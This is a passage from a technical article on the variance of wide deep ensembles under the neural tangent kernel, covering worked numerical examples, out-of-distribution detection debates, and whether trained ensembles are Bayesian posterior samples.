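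Training corrects each ensemble member's random initial function f₀ at the training inputs X, which subtracts Q(x) f₀(X) from f₀(x) at any input x. The variance at x is the variance of what remains, so the members agree more closely when Q(x) f₀(X) is closer to f₀(x). At a training input the two are equal and the variance is 0. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, point out that in this limit the variance comes entirely from the random initial function.

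In this limit, training only reduces or reshapes disagreement that the networks already had at initialization. If they all started from f₀ = 0, the wide networks would converge to the same function, Q(x)Y, and the ensemble variance would be 0 everywhere, even far from the data. Liu and colleagues discuss starting from f₀ = 0 because one well-known way to get a constant kernel, multiplying the network's output by a large constant, requires it.

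### The running example after training

Suppose the running example has one training input x₁ with target 1, and we ask for a prediction at an input 60° away, so that r = 0.5. The matrices are now single numbers:

Q = Θ(0.5)/Θ(1) = 0.942/2 = 0.471

mean = 0.471 × 1 = 0.471

variance = 1 + 0.471² × 1 − 2 × 0.471 × 0.609 = 0.648

Training on one example 60° away reduces the variance from 1 to about two-thirds, and 95% of trained networks will predict a value between −1.11 and 2.05.

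If a member's initial output is −0.5 at x₁ and 0.2 at the test input, it starts 1.5 below the target at x₁. Training raises its output by 1.5 at x₁ and by 0.471 × 1.5 = 0.707 at the test input, so its final prediction at the test input is 0.907. A member that starts at 0.8 at x₁ and 0.9 at the test input needs a correction of only 0.2 at x₁, and its final prediction at the test input is 0.994.

With one training input the matrix exponential is the number e^(−2t), so we can also follow the distribution through training:

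| Training time t | Mean at x₁ | Variance at x₁ | Mean at test input | Variance at test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.135 | 0.298 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.018 | 0.407 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.0003 | 0.463 | 0.651 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0.471 | 0.648 |

Depth changes both kernels. With two hidden layers instead of one, the mean at the test input is 0.450 and the variance is 0.587. With three, they are 0.434 and 0.547. Deeper networks have flatter initial functions, so the values at x₁ and 60° away are more strongly correlated, and the correction at x₁ removes more of the randomness at the test input.

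### Checks on finite networks

The papers that derived the formula also compared it with trained networks. Jacot and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 50 and width 1,000 on four points of the unit circle, with ten random initialisations per width. The means and spreads of the trained functions looked close to the predicted ones at both widths. This is only a rough check, because the comparison was by eye and a variance estimated from ten Gaussian draws is typically off by almost half.

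They also tracked the kernel in networks of width 500 and 10,000. After 200 training steps, the kernel had visibly grown in the narrower networks but hardly changed in the wider ones.

Lee and colleagues ran a stronger test of the ensemble distribution. They trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and evaluated them on inputs along the line between two training points from different classes. The mean and two-standard-deviation band of the 100 networks' outputs matched the formula throughout training. The test could distinguish the formula from the Gaussian process that results from training only the output layer, which had a similar but noticeably different band.

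Their other experiments compared individual networks with their linearised versions. One used a wide residual network, a convolutional network with skip connections, with 1,024 channels per layer. They trained it on all 50,000 images of a standard colour-photograph data set, using small batches and momentum, and found strong agreement. This supports linearisation for a realistic architecture, but comparing one network at a time does not test the spread across an ensemble.

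They found that the gap between a network and its linearisation shrank with width but grew with the number of training examples (varied from 32 to 4,096), so a width that suffices for a small data set may be too small for a large one. The kernel's drift during training shrank roughly as 1/n, while the difference between one network's initial kernel and the infinite-width limit shrinks only as 1/√n. At large finite widths, the main error in using Θ therefore comes from each member starting with a slightly different kernel. Each network's own initial kernel predicted its training more accurately than Θ did.

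These experiments show agreement at particular widths, and the theorems of 2018 and 2019 give no explicit bound on the distance between the distribution of trained networks and the Gaussian process. In *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025) prove one for networks with one hidden layer. For a network with n hidden units, the squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most a constant times (log n)/n at any test input and any training time. Going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 shrinks the bound on the distance by a factor of about seven. The bound also holds for training times that grow as a power of the width.

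### What the result assumes

The first assumption is that the network uses the NTK parameterisation, which scales the weights by 1/√n in its formula. Most software uses the standard parameterisation, which omits this factor but starts from the same distribution of functions. Its gradients are so large in wide networks that the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep training stable, as He and colleagues note.

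Lee and colleagues showed that linearisation also holds in the standard version, and gave the layer-by-layer learning rates that make the two versions train identically. With one learning rate for all layers, the standard version trains each layer at a rate proportional to its number of inputs, relative to the widest layer. The first layer has a fixed number of inputs, so it effectively stops learning as the network widens. In a network with a single hidden layer, only the output weights then train, and Θ becomes a multiple of K. The prediction in the running example then has mean 0.609 and variance 0.629 instead of 0.471 and 0.648. The choice of version, which is a software convention, can therefore change an ensemble's uncertainty even when the initial functions are identical.

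The closed-form solution also requires squared error, because only that loss makes the driving term linear in f. With the cross-entropy loss used in classification, the linearised network still follows a simple differential equation, but the equation must be solved numerically and the trained outputs are no longer Gaussian. The derivation also assumes exact targets and no penalty on the size of the weights.

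The learning rate η has to be small because each finite step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector of Θ(X,X) by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues proved their theorem for learning rates below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. In the running example, which has a single training point, both are 2 and the bound is 0.5.

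Training also has to run to convergence, which can take very long because the time depends on the smallest eigenvalues. For a batch of 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. An error along the second eigenvector therefore takes about 42 times as long to remove as one along the first, and hundreds of smaller eigenvalues follow. If training stops early, the ensemble still follows a Gaussian process, but one that depends on the stopping time, and its members still disagree at the training inputs.

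The smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X,X) must also be positive. If two training examples have the same input but different targets, no function fits both and Θ(X,X) has no inverse. Mosig García and colleagues cite a proof that for one hidden layer the matrix is invertible under mild conditions: the activation function is not a polynomial and the training inputs are in general position.

Finally, the theorems require smoother activation functions than ReLU. Jacot and colleagues assume a bounded second derivative to prove that the kernel stays constant, and Lee and colleagues assume a slope without jumps, but the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. Mosig García and colleagues also require the activation to be bounded, which allows tanh but not ReLU. The three proofs therefore don't cover the running example. Jacot and colleagues suspected that their smoothness condition only made the proof easier, and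 the ReLU networks in the early experiments behaved as the formula predicts.

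## Where does this theory say an ensemble will be uncertain, and is it right?

The variance formula for trained wide networks depends only on the training inputs and the kernels K and Θ, so we can work out where the members will disagree without training any of them. The variance is 0 at every training input, even if the target there is wrong.

### Angle and length

In the running example with one training input x₁ and target 1, the prediction at a new input depends on its length and its angle from x₁.

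| Angle from x₁ | Mean, length 1 | Variance, length 1 | Variance, length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.801 | 0.230 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 0.471 | 0.648 | 2.59 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0.924 | 3.70 |
| 120° | −0.029 | 1.007 | 4.03 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The variance before training was 1 at every input of length 1, so training slightly increased the disagreement at 120°. A member that starts low at x₁ tends to start low at 120° too. Training raises its output at x₁ but pushes it a little lower at 120°, because Θ is slightly negative at that angle. Conditioning a Gaussian process on data can never raise its variance, so training these networks is not the same as conditioning their initial distribution.

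The last column is four times the one before it. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x), so doubling the input doubles every member's output and quadruples the variance. The variance grows without limit as inputs get longer, except on the ray through x₁, where it is always 0. At 1,000x₁, every member predicts exactly 1,000. With biases, this exception disappears because one training point no longer fixes the slope along the ray.

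With a bounded activation function, the variance cannot grow without limit. One example is a network with one hidden layer of erf units, σ² = 1 and no biases, where erf is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Its variance before training is 0.46 for inputs of length 1 and 0.70 for inputs of length 2, and it never exceeds 1. After training on x₁, the variance along the ray through x₁ rises from 0 towards a ceiling of 0.21. Two ensembles that fit the same data equally well can therefore have very different error bars far from it, solely because of their activation functions.

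### The labels do not matter

As with any Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the targets Y affect the mean but not the variance. If we change the target at x₁ from 1 to 1,000, the mean prediction 60° away changes from 0.471 to 471, but the standard deviation there stays at 0.8. Before training, nearly every member's output at x₁ was between −4 and 4. A target of 1,000 is strong evidence that this scale was wrong, so a sensible forecaster would widen the error bars everywhere.

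A wide ensemble has exactly the same variance on two data sets with the same inputs, even if the targets vary gently in one and jump between neighbouring points in the other. This is a serious limitation because the labels are often the only evidence of how hard a function is to predict.

Statisticians usually adjust the scale and shape of a Gaussian process's kernel until the observed targets look plausible under the prior, so the labels affect the variance through the kernel. Training does not change the kernels of a wide ensemble, so the labels can affect its variance only if an engineer uses them to tune the architecture or the initial weight variances. Adlam and colleagues did this tuning for their Gaussian process classifiers, with 250 trials against a validation set, and found that performance was sensitive to the settings.

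Another approach takes the kernel from a network already trained on the labels. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) train one network and linearise it around its trained weights. They then make several copies of the linear model, randomly perturb each copy's weights, and refit it to the data. Under certain conditions, the refitted copies are samples from a Gaussian process posterior whose kernel is the trained network's own tangent kernel. The method matched or beat leading alternatives, including deep ensembles, with less computation. These results support using a learned kernel but do not test the infinite-width formula.

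### Stopping early

When training stops early, the members' outputs at the training inputs still vary, more along some directions than others. By time t, their variance along an eigenvector of Θ(X,X) with eigenvalue λ has been multiplied by e^(−2λt), so the ensemble's uncertainty falls fastest along the directions with large eigenvalues.

Adding a second training input to the running example, 60° from the first, gives eigenvalues of 2.942 for a change that moves both outputs together and 1.058 for a change that raises one and lowers the other. At the start, the average of the two outputs has variance 0.804 and half their difference has variance 0.196. By t = 0.5, the variance of the average has fallen to 0.042 and the variance of half the difference to 0.068. The members' disagreement has therefore shifted from mostly the overall level to mostly the difference between the two points.

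The contrast is much larger with real data. For the handwritten digits that Jacot and colleagues studied, training long enough to remove 86% of the variance along the first eigenvector removes only about 5% along the second. An ensemble whose training stops early is therefore uncertain about the patterns the network learns slowly, whether or not the data determine them.

### Joint predictions

The formula also gives the covariance between predictions at different inputs. Suppose two test inputs are each 60° from x₁ on opposite sides, so they are 120° apart. Each has variance 0.648, and their covariance is −0.243, compared with +0.109 before training. Training makes every member fit the label at x₁ but doesn't fix its slope there, so a member that is above the ensemble mean on one side is likely to be below it on the other.

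Separate error bars don't show how the two predictions covary. Treating the predictions as independent gives a variance of 0.324 for their average and 1.30 for their difference, but the correct values are 0.203 and 1.78. Anyone who adds or compares an ensemble's predictions needs the covariances.

Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, used them to predict how much the test loss varies between ensemble members. The loss averages over 10,000 test inputs. If errors at different inputs were independent, this average would hardly vary between members, so the prediction depends on the covariances. They compared the prediction with ensembles of 150 networks for each training-set size, trained on handwritten digits, colour photographs and simulated particle-detector readings. Each hidden layer had only 30 units.

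The standard deviation of the loss, divided by its mean, had the same order of magnitude at infinite width as in the small networks. With enough training data, this ratio hardly depended on the size of the training set at either width. The agreement is encouraging for such narrow networks, but it is a loose test, because one number that summarises 10,000 inputs can be about right even if many of the individual covariances are wrong. The theory also clearly failed in one case, on the colour photographs, where it did not predict the sharp rise in the ratio that occurred in the finite networks when the biases learned faster than the weights.

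### Calibration at infinite width

In 2020, Adlam and colleagues ran the first extensive evaluation of uncertainty in infinitely wide networks. They used Bayesian conditioning with the kernel K, but reported the same trends with the tangent kernel.

On the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, the Gaussian process's advantage in calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was larger for convolutional architectures than for fully connected ones. The experiments also used photographs with simulated fog and photographs from outside the ten classes, showing house numbers (SVHN) or other objects (CIFAR-100).

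| Test images | Measure | Convolutional network | Convolutional Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.576 | 0.609 |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, heaviest fog | Accuracy | 0.287 | 0.289 |
| CIFAR-10, heaviest fog | Calibration error | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| SVHN | Mean confidence | 0.718 | 0.463 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean confidence | 0.812 | 0.474 |

The network here used settings tuned for the Gaussian process. Tuning the network separately raised its accuracy to 0.632, but its calibration error was still 0.265.

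The Gaussian process was less confident than the network on familiar images too, so its lower confidence in the last two rows doesn't by itself make it better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Detection depends on how far confidence falls below its level on familiar images. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so on CIFAR-10 it was at most 0.86 for the network and between 0.58 and 0.64 for the Gaussian process. On SVHN, confidence therefore fell by at most 0.14 for the network and by between 0.12 and 0.18 for the Gaussian process, which is little difference. On CIFAR-100, it fell more for the Gaussian process, by at least 0.10 compared with at most 0.05 for the network.

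Comparisons with actual ensembles were mixed. The Gaussian process had a lower or equal error on all eight small regression data sets, and assigned higher probability to the test targets on five. Adlam and colleagues also put a Gaussian process on top of the features of one trained network and compared it with an ensemble of five such networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At the median corruption, the ensemble was more accurate (0.866 against 0.834), but the Gaussian process had the lower calibration error (0.017 against 0.066). Good calibration at infinite width is therefore well supported for 2020-era models of modest accuracy, but this is not the same as high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

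### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

Many users want an ensemble to warn them when an input is unlike the training data. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argued in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that infinite-width kernels give no reason to expect this. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) developed the argument further in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*.

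With the squared exponential kernel, high uncertainty is a useful warning that training data are scarce. The posterior variance at x is a constant minus a weighted sum of the kernel values between x and the training inputs. Each kernel value shrinks as x moves away from that input, so the sum resembles a standard density estimate, which places a small bump on every training point. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data.

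The argument works only if the prior variance is the same everywhere and the kernel falls with distance. ReLU kernels have neither property. In the running example, the prior variance K(x,x) is the squared length of x, and the covariance with x₁ grows with distance from the origin along the ray through x₁. The ensemble formula starts from the same K(x,x), so it has the same problem.

D'Angelo and Henning add a thought experiment that does not depend on kernels. Suppose only two functions are possible, and they differ at every input. A single noiseless observation shows which one is true, so no uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from the data. Bayesian inference is correct here, but its uncertainty cannot be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

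Their experiments used problems simple enough to plot. They placed 50 training points on two concentric rings and measured the uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. The squared exponential kernel gave high uncertainty in both regions, but the ReLU kernel did not. Finite Bayesian networks of moderate width showed patterns similar to those of their infinite-width counterparts, so the ReLU kernel's failure was not an artefact of the infinite-width limit.

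### What happens on images

The same paper contains evidence against a strong reading of the objection. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, then used the posterior standard deviation to detect images of anything else. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one (0.5 is guessing). For pictures of clothing, the ReLU kernel scored 0.995 and the squared exponential kernel between 0.893 and 0.990, depending on its length scale. For the other eight digits, the ReLU kernel scored 0.884 and the best squared exponential kernel 0.892.

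So the kernel that works in two dimensions had no clear advantage on images. Their explanation is that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images, and some unfamiliar images are closer to the training set than some genuine test images are. Pixel values also have a fixed range, so images can't reach the extreme vector lengths where ReLU variance behaves most oddly.

High scores on a few chosen data sets leave most of the input space untested. D'Angelo and Henning therefore propose searching for the inputs where the model is most certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. With the ReLU kernel on digits, the most certain points they found barely looked like digits.

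More recent tests also show that disagreement is useful on image benchmarks. In *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on four sets of small greyscale images and measured how well uncertainty separated each set from the others and from a distorted version of itself. The average AUROC was 0.923 for ensembles of 3 networks and 0.940 for ensembles of 15. A single network trained to approximate the variance of a Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ reached 0.966. This is the variance of a modified ensemble, and the method approximates Θ using only the last layer's gradients, so the result supports kernel-based uncertainty in general more than the formula for ordinary ensembles.

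How well disagreement identifies unfamiliar images also depends on how it is measured. On CIFAR-10, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared several ways to compute an epistemic score from a set of predicted probabilities. Mutual information, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the members' average uncertainty, separated unfamiliar images most reliably. A score based only on the members' top choices did worse, because it is 0 whenever they all pick the same class.

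*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) also supports the objection. It compared methods for two-class problems and found that all of them were fairly well calibrated on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, every fully connected ReLU model gave probabilities near 0 or 1, regardless of the number of training points, while a Gaussian process classifier gave probabilities around 0.5. This is probably partly because ReLU outputs grow with the length of the input, and a classifier turns large outputs into extreme probabilities. Good calibration on a test set is therefore not evidence that a model will behave well on unfamiliar data.

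### Choosing a better kernel

One reply is to choose an architecture whose kernel has the right properties. D'Angelo and Henning show that a network with cosine activations has a kernel close to the squared exponential, and that the two kernels give nearly the same uncertainty on the two-dimensional problems. Another option is to specify the Gaussian process prior directly and train a Bayesian neural network to follow it. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) found that this detected unfamiliar inputs better than priors on the weights did. But on images, the result depended heavily on which inputs the method used to enforce the prior. Choosing those inputs well requires some idea of the unfamiliar data in advance, which users usually lack.

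A kernel that is better at flagging unfamiliar inputs can be worse at prediction. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy points from a sine curve with the squared exponential kernel and with a periodic one. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty didn't rise outside the range of the data. That confidence is justified if the function is periodic, because a prior that constrains more tightly how a function continues leaves less reason for uncertainty far from the data.

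This suggests a more basic reply to the objection, which is that epistemic uncertainty was never suited to detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that uncertainty about an input's label is different from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a standard detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

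Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles don't solve this problem, because they also learn only what helps predict the training labels. The members of an ensemble trained on those three classes could confidently agree that a dog is a cat, because the task didn't require them to learn a feature that separates the two. Even if the infinite-width formula correctly predicts how much the members disagree here, a user who treats low disagreement as a sign of familiar input will be misled.

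## Is a trained ensemble a set of samples from a Bayesian posterior?

An ensemble trained in the ordinary way is not a set of samples from a Bayesian posterior, even in the infinite-width limit. In that limit, the trained networks are independent draws from a Gaussian process, but in general no prior fixed in advance has that process as its posterior for every data set. He and colleagues took up the question in 2020, when it was under debate. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had just argued, on grounds that don't involve infinite width, that deep ensembles approximate a Bayesian posterior.

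### Two kernels where a posterior has one

Conditioning a Gaussian process with kernel k on noiseless data gives the variance

k(x,x) − k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ k(X,x)

For trained wide networks the variance is

K(x,x) + Q(x) K(X,X) Q(x)ᵀ − 2 Q(x) K(X,x)

The posterior formula uses a single kernel, K, while the formula for networks also contains Θ, through Q(x) = Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹. If K were a constant multiple of Θ, the constant would cancel and Q(x) would equal K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹. The last two terms would then combine into −K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ K(X,x), giving the posterior variance for the prior GP(0, K). Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that the formula cannot be interpreted as a posterior variance unless the two kernels are proportional.

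No other prior makes the trained networks posterior samples for every training set. Suppose some kernel P did, and take a training set with one input x₁ and target y₁. The mean of the trained networks at x is y₁ Θ(x,x₁)/Θ(x₁,x₁), and the posterior mean under P is y₁ P(x,x₁)/P(x₁,x₁). Both kernels are symmetric, so these means can agree for every pair of inputs only if P = cΘ for some constant c. The variances must agree too. In the running example, the posterior variance under cΘ is 1.556c at an input 60° from x₁ and 1.949c at 90°, while the trained networks have variances of 0.648 and 0.924. Matching the variance at 60° requires c = 0.417 and matching it at 90° requires c = 0.474, so no value of c works.

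For a single training set, a matching prior does exist. With x₁ as the only training input and x the test input 60° away, let the prior variance be 1 at x₁ and 0.870 at x, with a covariance of 0.471. Conditioning on a target of 1 gives a mean of 0.471 and a variance of 0.870 − 0.471² = 0.648, as in the trained ensemble. But this prior depends on where x₁ is and in general stops matching the ensemble when we add another example, so it can't represent beliefs held before seeing the data.

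Each trained ensemble member, f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)), is the posterior mean for a Gaussian process prior with kernel Θ and mean function f₀, the member's own initial function. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about classifiers. In the running example, the member that started at −0.5 at x₁ and 0.2 at the test input ended at 0.907, and the posterior variance under that member's prior is 1.556. The ensemble variance of 0.648 measures how much the members' posterior means differ and leaves out the uncertainty around each of them.

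### Sample, then optimise

There is one kind of model for which training from a random start does produce posterior samples. Take a linear model g(x) = φ(x)·w, where φ(x) is a fixed list of features and the prior makes each weight in w an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Draw w from this prior, then run gradient descent on the squared error until the model fits the data. As in the linearised network, training adjusts w only in the directions that affect the training outputs, and it leaves the rest of the random draw as it was. The trained function is

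g(x) = g₀(x) + k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ (Y − g₀(X))

with k(x,x') = φ(x)·φ(x'). Its mean and covariance over the random draw are those of the posterior, so each run gives one exact posterior sample.

Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani described the procedure in *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models* (2017), a paper for the workshop Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits the idea to a 2010 paper by Papandreou and Yuille, and He and colleagues trace related ideas to a 1991 astrophysics paper. The thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) builds on the procedure because a sample is a single vector, whereas the posterior's covariance matrix can be too large to store.

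A wide network is also linear in its weights, with the gradient ∇f₀(x) as its features, but ordinary training does not produce posterior samples because of how the network is initialized. The network's output is a linear function of its last-layer weights, so f₀(x) equals the last-layer part of the gradient times those weights. In the linear model, the initial function therefore has random values for the last layer's weights and zeros for all the earlier layers' weights. Training then changes the earlier layers' weights too, although they had no prior randomness in the linear model.

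The same gap shows up in the kernels. The last layer contributes K to Θ, so

Θ(x,x') = K(x,x') + Δ(x,x')

where Δ is the contribution of all the earlier layers. In the running example Δ is 1 for identical inputs and 0.333 at 60°. The initial functions have kernel K and so lack the variance Δ. He (2022), in *On Kernel and Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, sums up the problem as missing variance at initialisation. We can either stop training the weights that have no prior randomness or give them some.

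### Training only the last layer

Suppose we freeze every layer except the last at its random initial values. Training then uses only the last layer's gradients, so the kernel that governs it is K instead of Θ. Both kernels in the formula are now K, so each trained network is an exact sample from the NNGP posterior, the posterior for the prior GP(0, K). In the running example, this posterior has mean 0.609 and variance 0.629 at the test input.

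A wide ensemble with one hidden layer, in the standard parameterisation and with one learning rate, effectively trains only its last layer. Its members are therefore samples from the NNGP posterior, even though it was not designed to be Bayesian, which is why its mean and variance matched the posterior's. Elsharkawy and colleagues deliberately train only the last layer to compare Bayesian inference with gradient descent at infinite width.

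The drawback is that the frozen layers provide random, fixed features. In the infinite-width limit, this only means using a different kernel, because the features would hardly change during training anyway. In a network of practical width, it also prevents feature learning, which many researchers regard as essential to the success of deep networks.

### Adding the missing variance

He and colleagues keep all the layers trainable and supply the missing variance by hand. For each ensemble member, their procedure is as follows:

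1. Draw the initial weights θ₀ in the usual way.
2. Draw a second, independent set of weights from the same distribution, set its last-layer entries to zero, and call the result θ*.
3. Define the function δ(x) = ∇f(x,θ₀)·θ*.
4. Train the sum f(x,θ) + δ(x) to fit the targets, starting from θ = θ₀. Only θ changes, and δ stays fixed.
5. Use the sum f + δ for predictions.

The function δ(x) is the rate at which the output at x changes when the weights move from θ₀ in the direction θ*. In the running example it is

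δ(x) = √(2/n) Σⱼ vⱼ (w*ⱼ·x)

where the sum runs over the hidden units that are active at x. It has the same active units and output weights as the initial network, but new random hidden weights w*ⱼ.

For a fixed θ₀, δ(x) is a weighted sum of the normally distributed entries of θ*, so it is Gaussian at any width. Its kernel is the earlier layers' contribution to the network's tangent kernel at θ₀. As the width grows, this kernel approaches Δ regardless of the draw of θ₀, so δ becomes independent of f₀. In the limit, the starting function f₀ + δ therefore follows GP(0, K + Δ), which is GP(0, Θ).

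Since δ doesn't depend on the trainable weights, adding it leaves the gradients unchanged, and Θ still governs training. Both kernels in the formula are now Θ, and a trained member is a sample from a Gaussian process with

mean: Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ Y

variance: Θ(x,x) − Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ Θ(X,x)

This is the NTK-GP posterior. Its mean is the same as that of a standard ensemble, because δ has mean 0.

For example, the member that starts at −0.5 at x₁ and 0.2 at the test input might have a δ of 0.4 at x₁ and −0.6 at the test input. The sum then starts at −0.1 at x₁ and −0.4 at the test input. Training raises it by 1.1 at x₁ and by 0.471 × 1.1 = 0.518 at the test input, so the final prediction there is 0.118, compared with 0.907 without δ.

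When the targets are noisy, the procedure also adds noise to each member's targets and a penalty on weight changes.

He and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't require large width. It trains the linearised network instead of the real one, starting from random weights in every layer. This is the original form of sample-then-optimise, so the result is an exact posterior sample at any width. But each member's prior kernel is its own finite-width tangent kernel, so different members sample slightly different posteriors. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by linearising every copy around the same trained network.

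### What the modification costs

Forward-mode automatic differentiation, a standard software technique, computes δ(x) without writing out the gradient. He and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as three ordinary evaluations of the network. The values of δ never change, so one pass over a fixed training set is enough to compute and store them, and the rest of training takes about as much computation as usual. Random crops and flips of the images reduce this saving because they change the inputs from one pass to the next.

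At test time, each new input needs its own δ(x). Each member also stores three sets of weights (the trained weights, θ₀ and θ*), where an ordinary member stores one. One referee at NeurIPS, which published the paper, doubted that marginal improvements justified the overhead, while another was less worried about it after reading the response.

The average of a small ensemble is also less precise, because every member now contains more randomness that training doesn't remove. In the running example, the average prediction of five members at the test input has a standard deviation of √(1.556/5) = 0.56 around the true mean, compared with √(0.648/5) = 0.36 for a standard ensemble. He et al. saw the same effect in small ensembles and suggested using separate networks for the mean and the uncertainty.

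### Which ensemble has the largest variance?

He and colleagues proved that the modified ensemble always has at least as much variance as the standard one, which in turn has at least as much as the last-layer ensemble. We can derive this from one expression. For a random function g with kernel k and any row of weights q, the variance of g(x) − q·g(X) is

V(k, q) = k(x,x) + q k(X,X) qᵀ − 2 q k(X,x)

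The standard ensemble has variance V(K, Q) and the modified ensemble V(Θ, Q). Since Θ = K + Δ, and V is a sum of terms that are each proportional to the kernel,

V(Θ, Q) = V(K, Q) + V(Δ, Q)

The extra term V(Δ, Q) is the variance of δ(x) − Q(x) δ(X), so it can't be negative. In the running example it is 1 + 0.471² − 2 × 0.471 × 0.333 = 0.908. Adding this to 0.648 gives 1.556.

The last-layer ensemble has variance V(K, q) with q = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹. This row of weights gives the best linear prediction of f₀(x) from f₀(X), so no other row, including Q(x), gives a smaller variance. In the running example, Q(x) gives 0.648 and q gives 0.629, a difference of (0.609 − 0.471)² = 0.019.

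| Angle from x₁ | Last layer only (NNGP posterior) | Standard ensemble | Modified ensemble (NTK-GP posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.716 |
| 60° | 0.629 | 0.648 | 1.556 |
| 90° | 0.899 | 0.924 | 1.949 |
| 120° | 0.988 | 1.007 | 1.998 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The standard ensemble is close to the NNGP posterior at every angle, although only the NNGP posterior comes from Bayes' rule. The modified ensemble is much wider than both, with about twice the variance of the standard ensemble far from x₁ and about three times at 30°.

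The proof covers whole covariance matrices, so the same ordering holds for the variance of any sum or difference of predictions. Plenk and colleagues extend the comparison between the standard ensemble and the NTK-GP posterior to the cross-entropy loss, using Gaussian approximations for both.

### How the modified ensembles performed

He and colleagues first checked the theory on a toy problem with a known answer. They drew 20 noisy points from the curve x sin(x), in two clusters with a gap between them, and trained ensembles of 20 networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The mean and error bars of the modified ensemble matched the exact NTK-GP posterior. Standard ensembles had narrower error bars, and both they and the exact NNGP posterior were overconfident away from the data. Another method, randomised priors, got the mean right but not the variance, because its networks start with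 covariance K rather than Θ.

The second test used Flight Delays, a large regression data set with flights in date order through 2008. Ensembles of five networks were trained on the first 700,000 flights and tested on five blocks of 100,000, the first immediately after the training data and the others starting at flights 2, 3, 4 and 5 million. The modified ensembles had slightly worse likelihood scores than standard ones on the earliest block, but their performance deteriorated less on later blocks, where conditions had changed more. Over all five blocks together, their error was also lower at every confidence level, and the gap was largest for the most confident predictions.

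A NeurIPS referee found the result on the earliest block surprising, because a likelihood score should penalise an ensemble whose error bars are too narrow. The referee asked whether the modified ensemble overestimates uncertainty near the data. This is plausible, since in the running example the modification increases the variance by the largest factor close to the training input.

For classification, He and colleagues treated the class labels as numerical targets. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on both MNIST digits and NotMNIST, a set of images of letters. The modified ten-member ensembles had about 0.2% more test error on the digits. But on the combined test set, where every answer to a letter counts as an error, their error among predictions with confidence above 0.6 was more than 15% lower than that of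 any alternative.

The improvement came from lower confidence on the letters. The larger modified ensembles also closely matched the exact NTK-GP posterior on both sets of images, which is good evidence that the method works as the theory predicts even with 200 units per layer.

The advantage disappeared in the last experiment, in which He et al. trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The modified ensembles were among the best at classifying the CIFAR-10 images, but on the combined test set the methods showed no clear difference in how error varied with confidence.

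This outcome depended on the size of the numerical targets, which the Bayesian theory doesn't determine. Training cannot change δ, so its size relative to the targets matters a great deal. In the main experiment, He and colleagues tuned the target size for each method. When they used one untuned value for all methods, the modified ensembles did slightly worse on familiar images and better than the others on unfamiliar ones. Larger targets tend to make predictions more confident, and choosing their size involves a trade-off between performance on familiar and unfamiliar images.

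### Is a wider posterior a better one?

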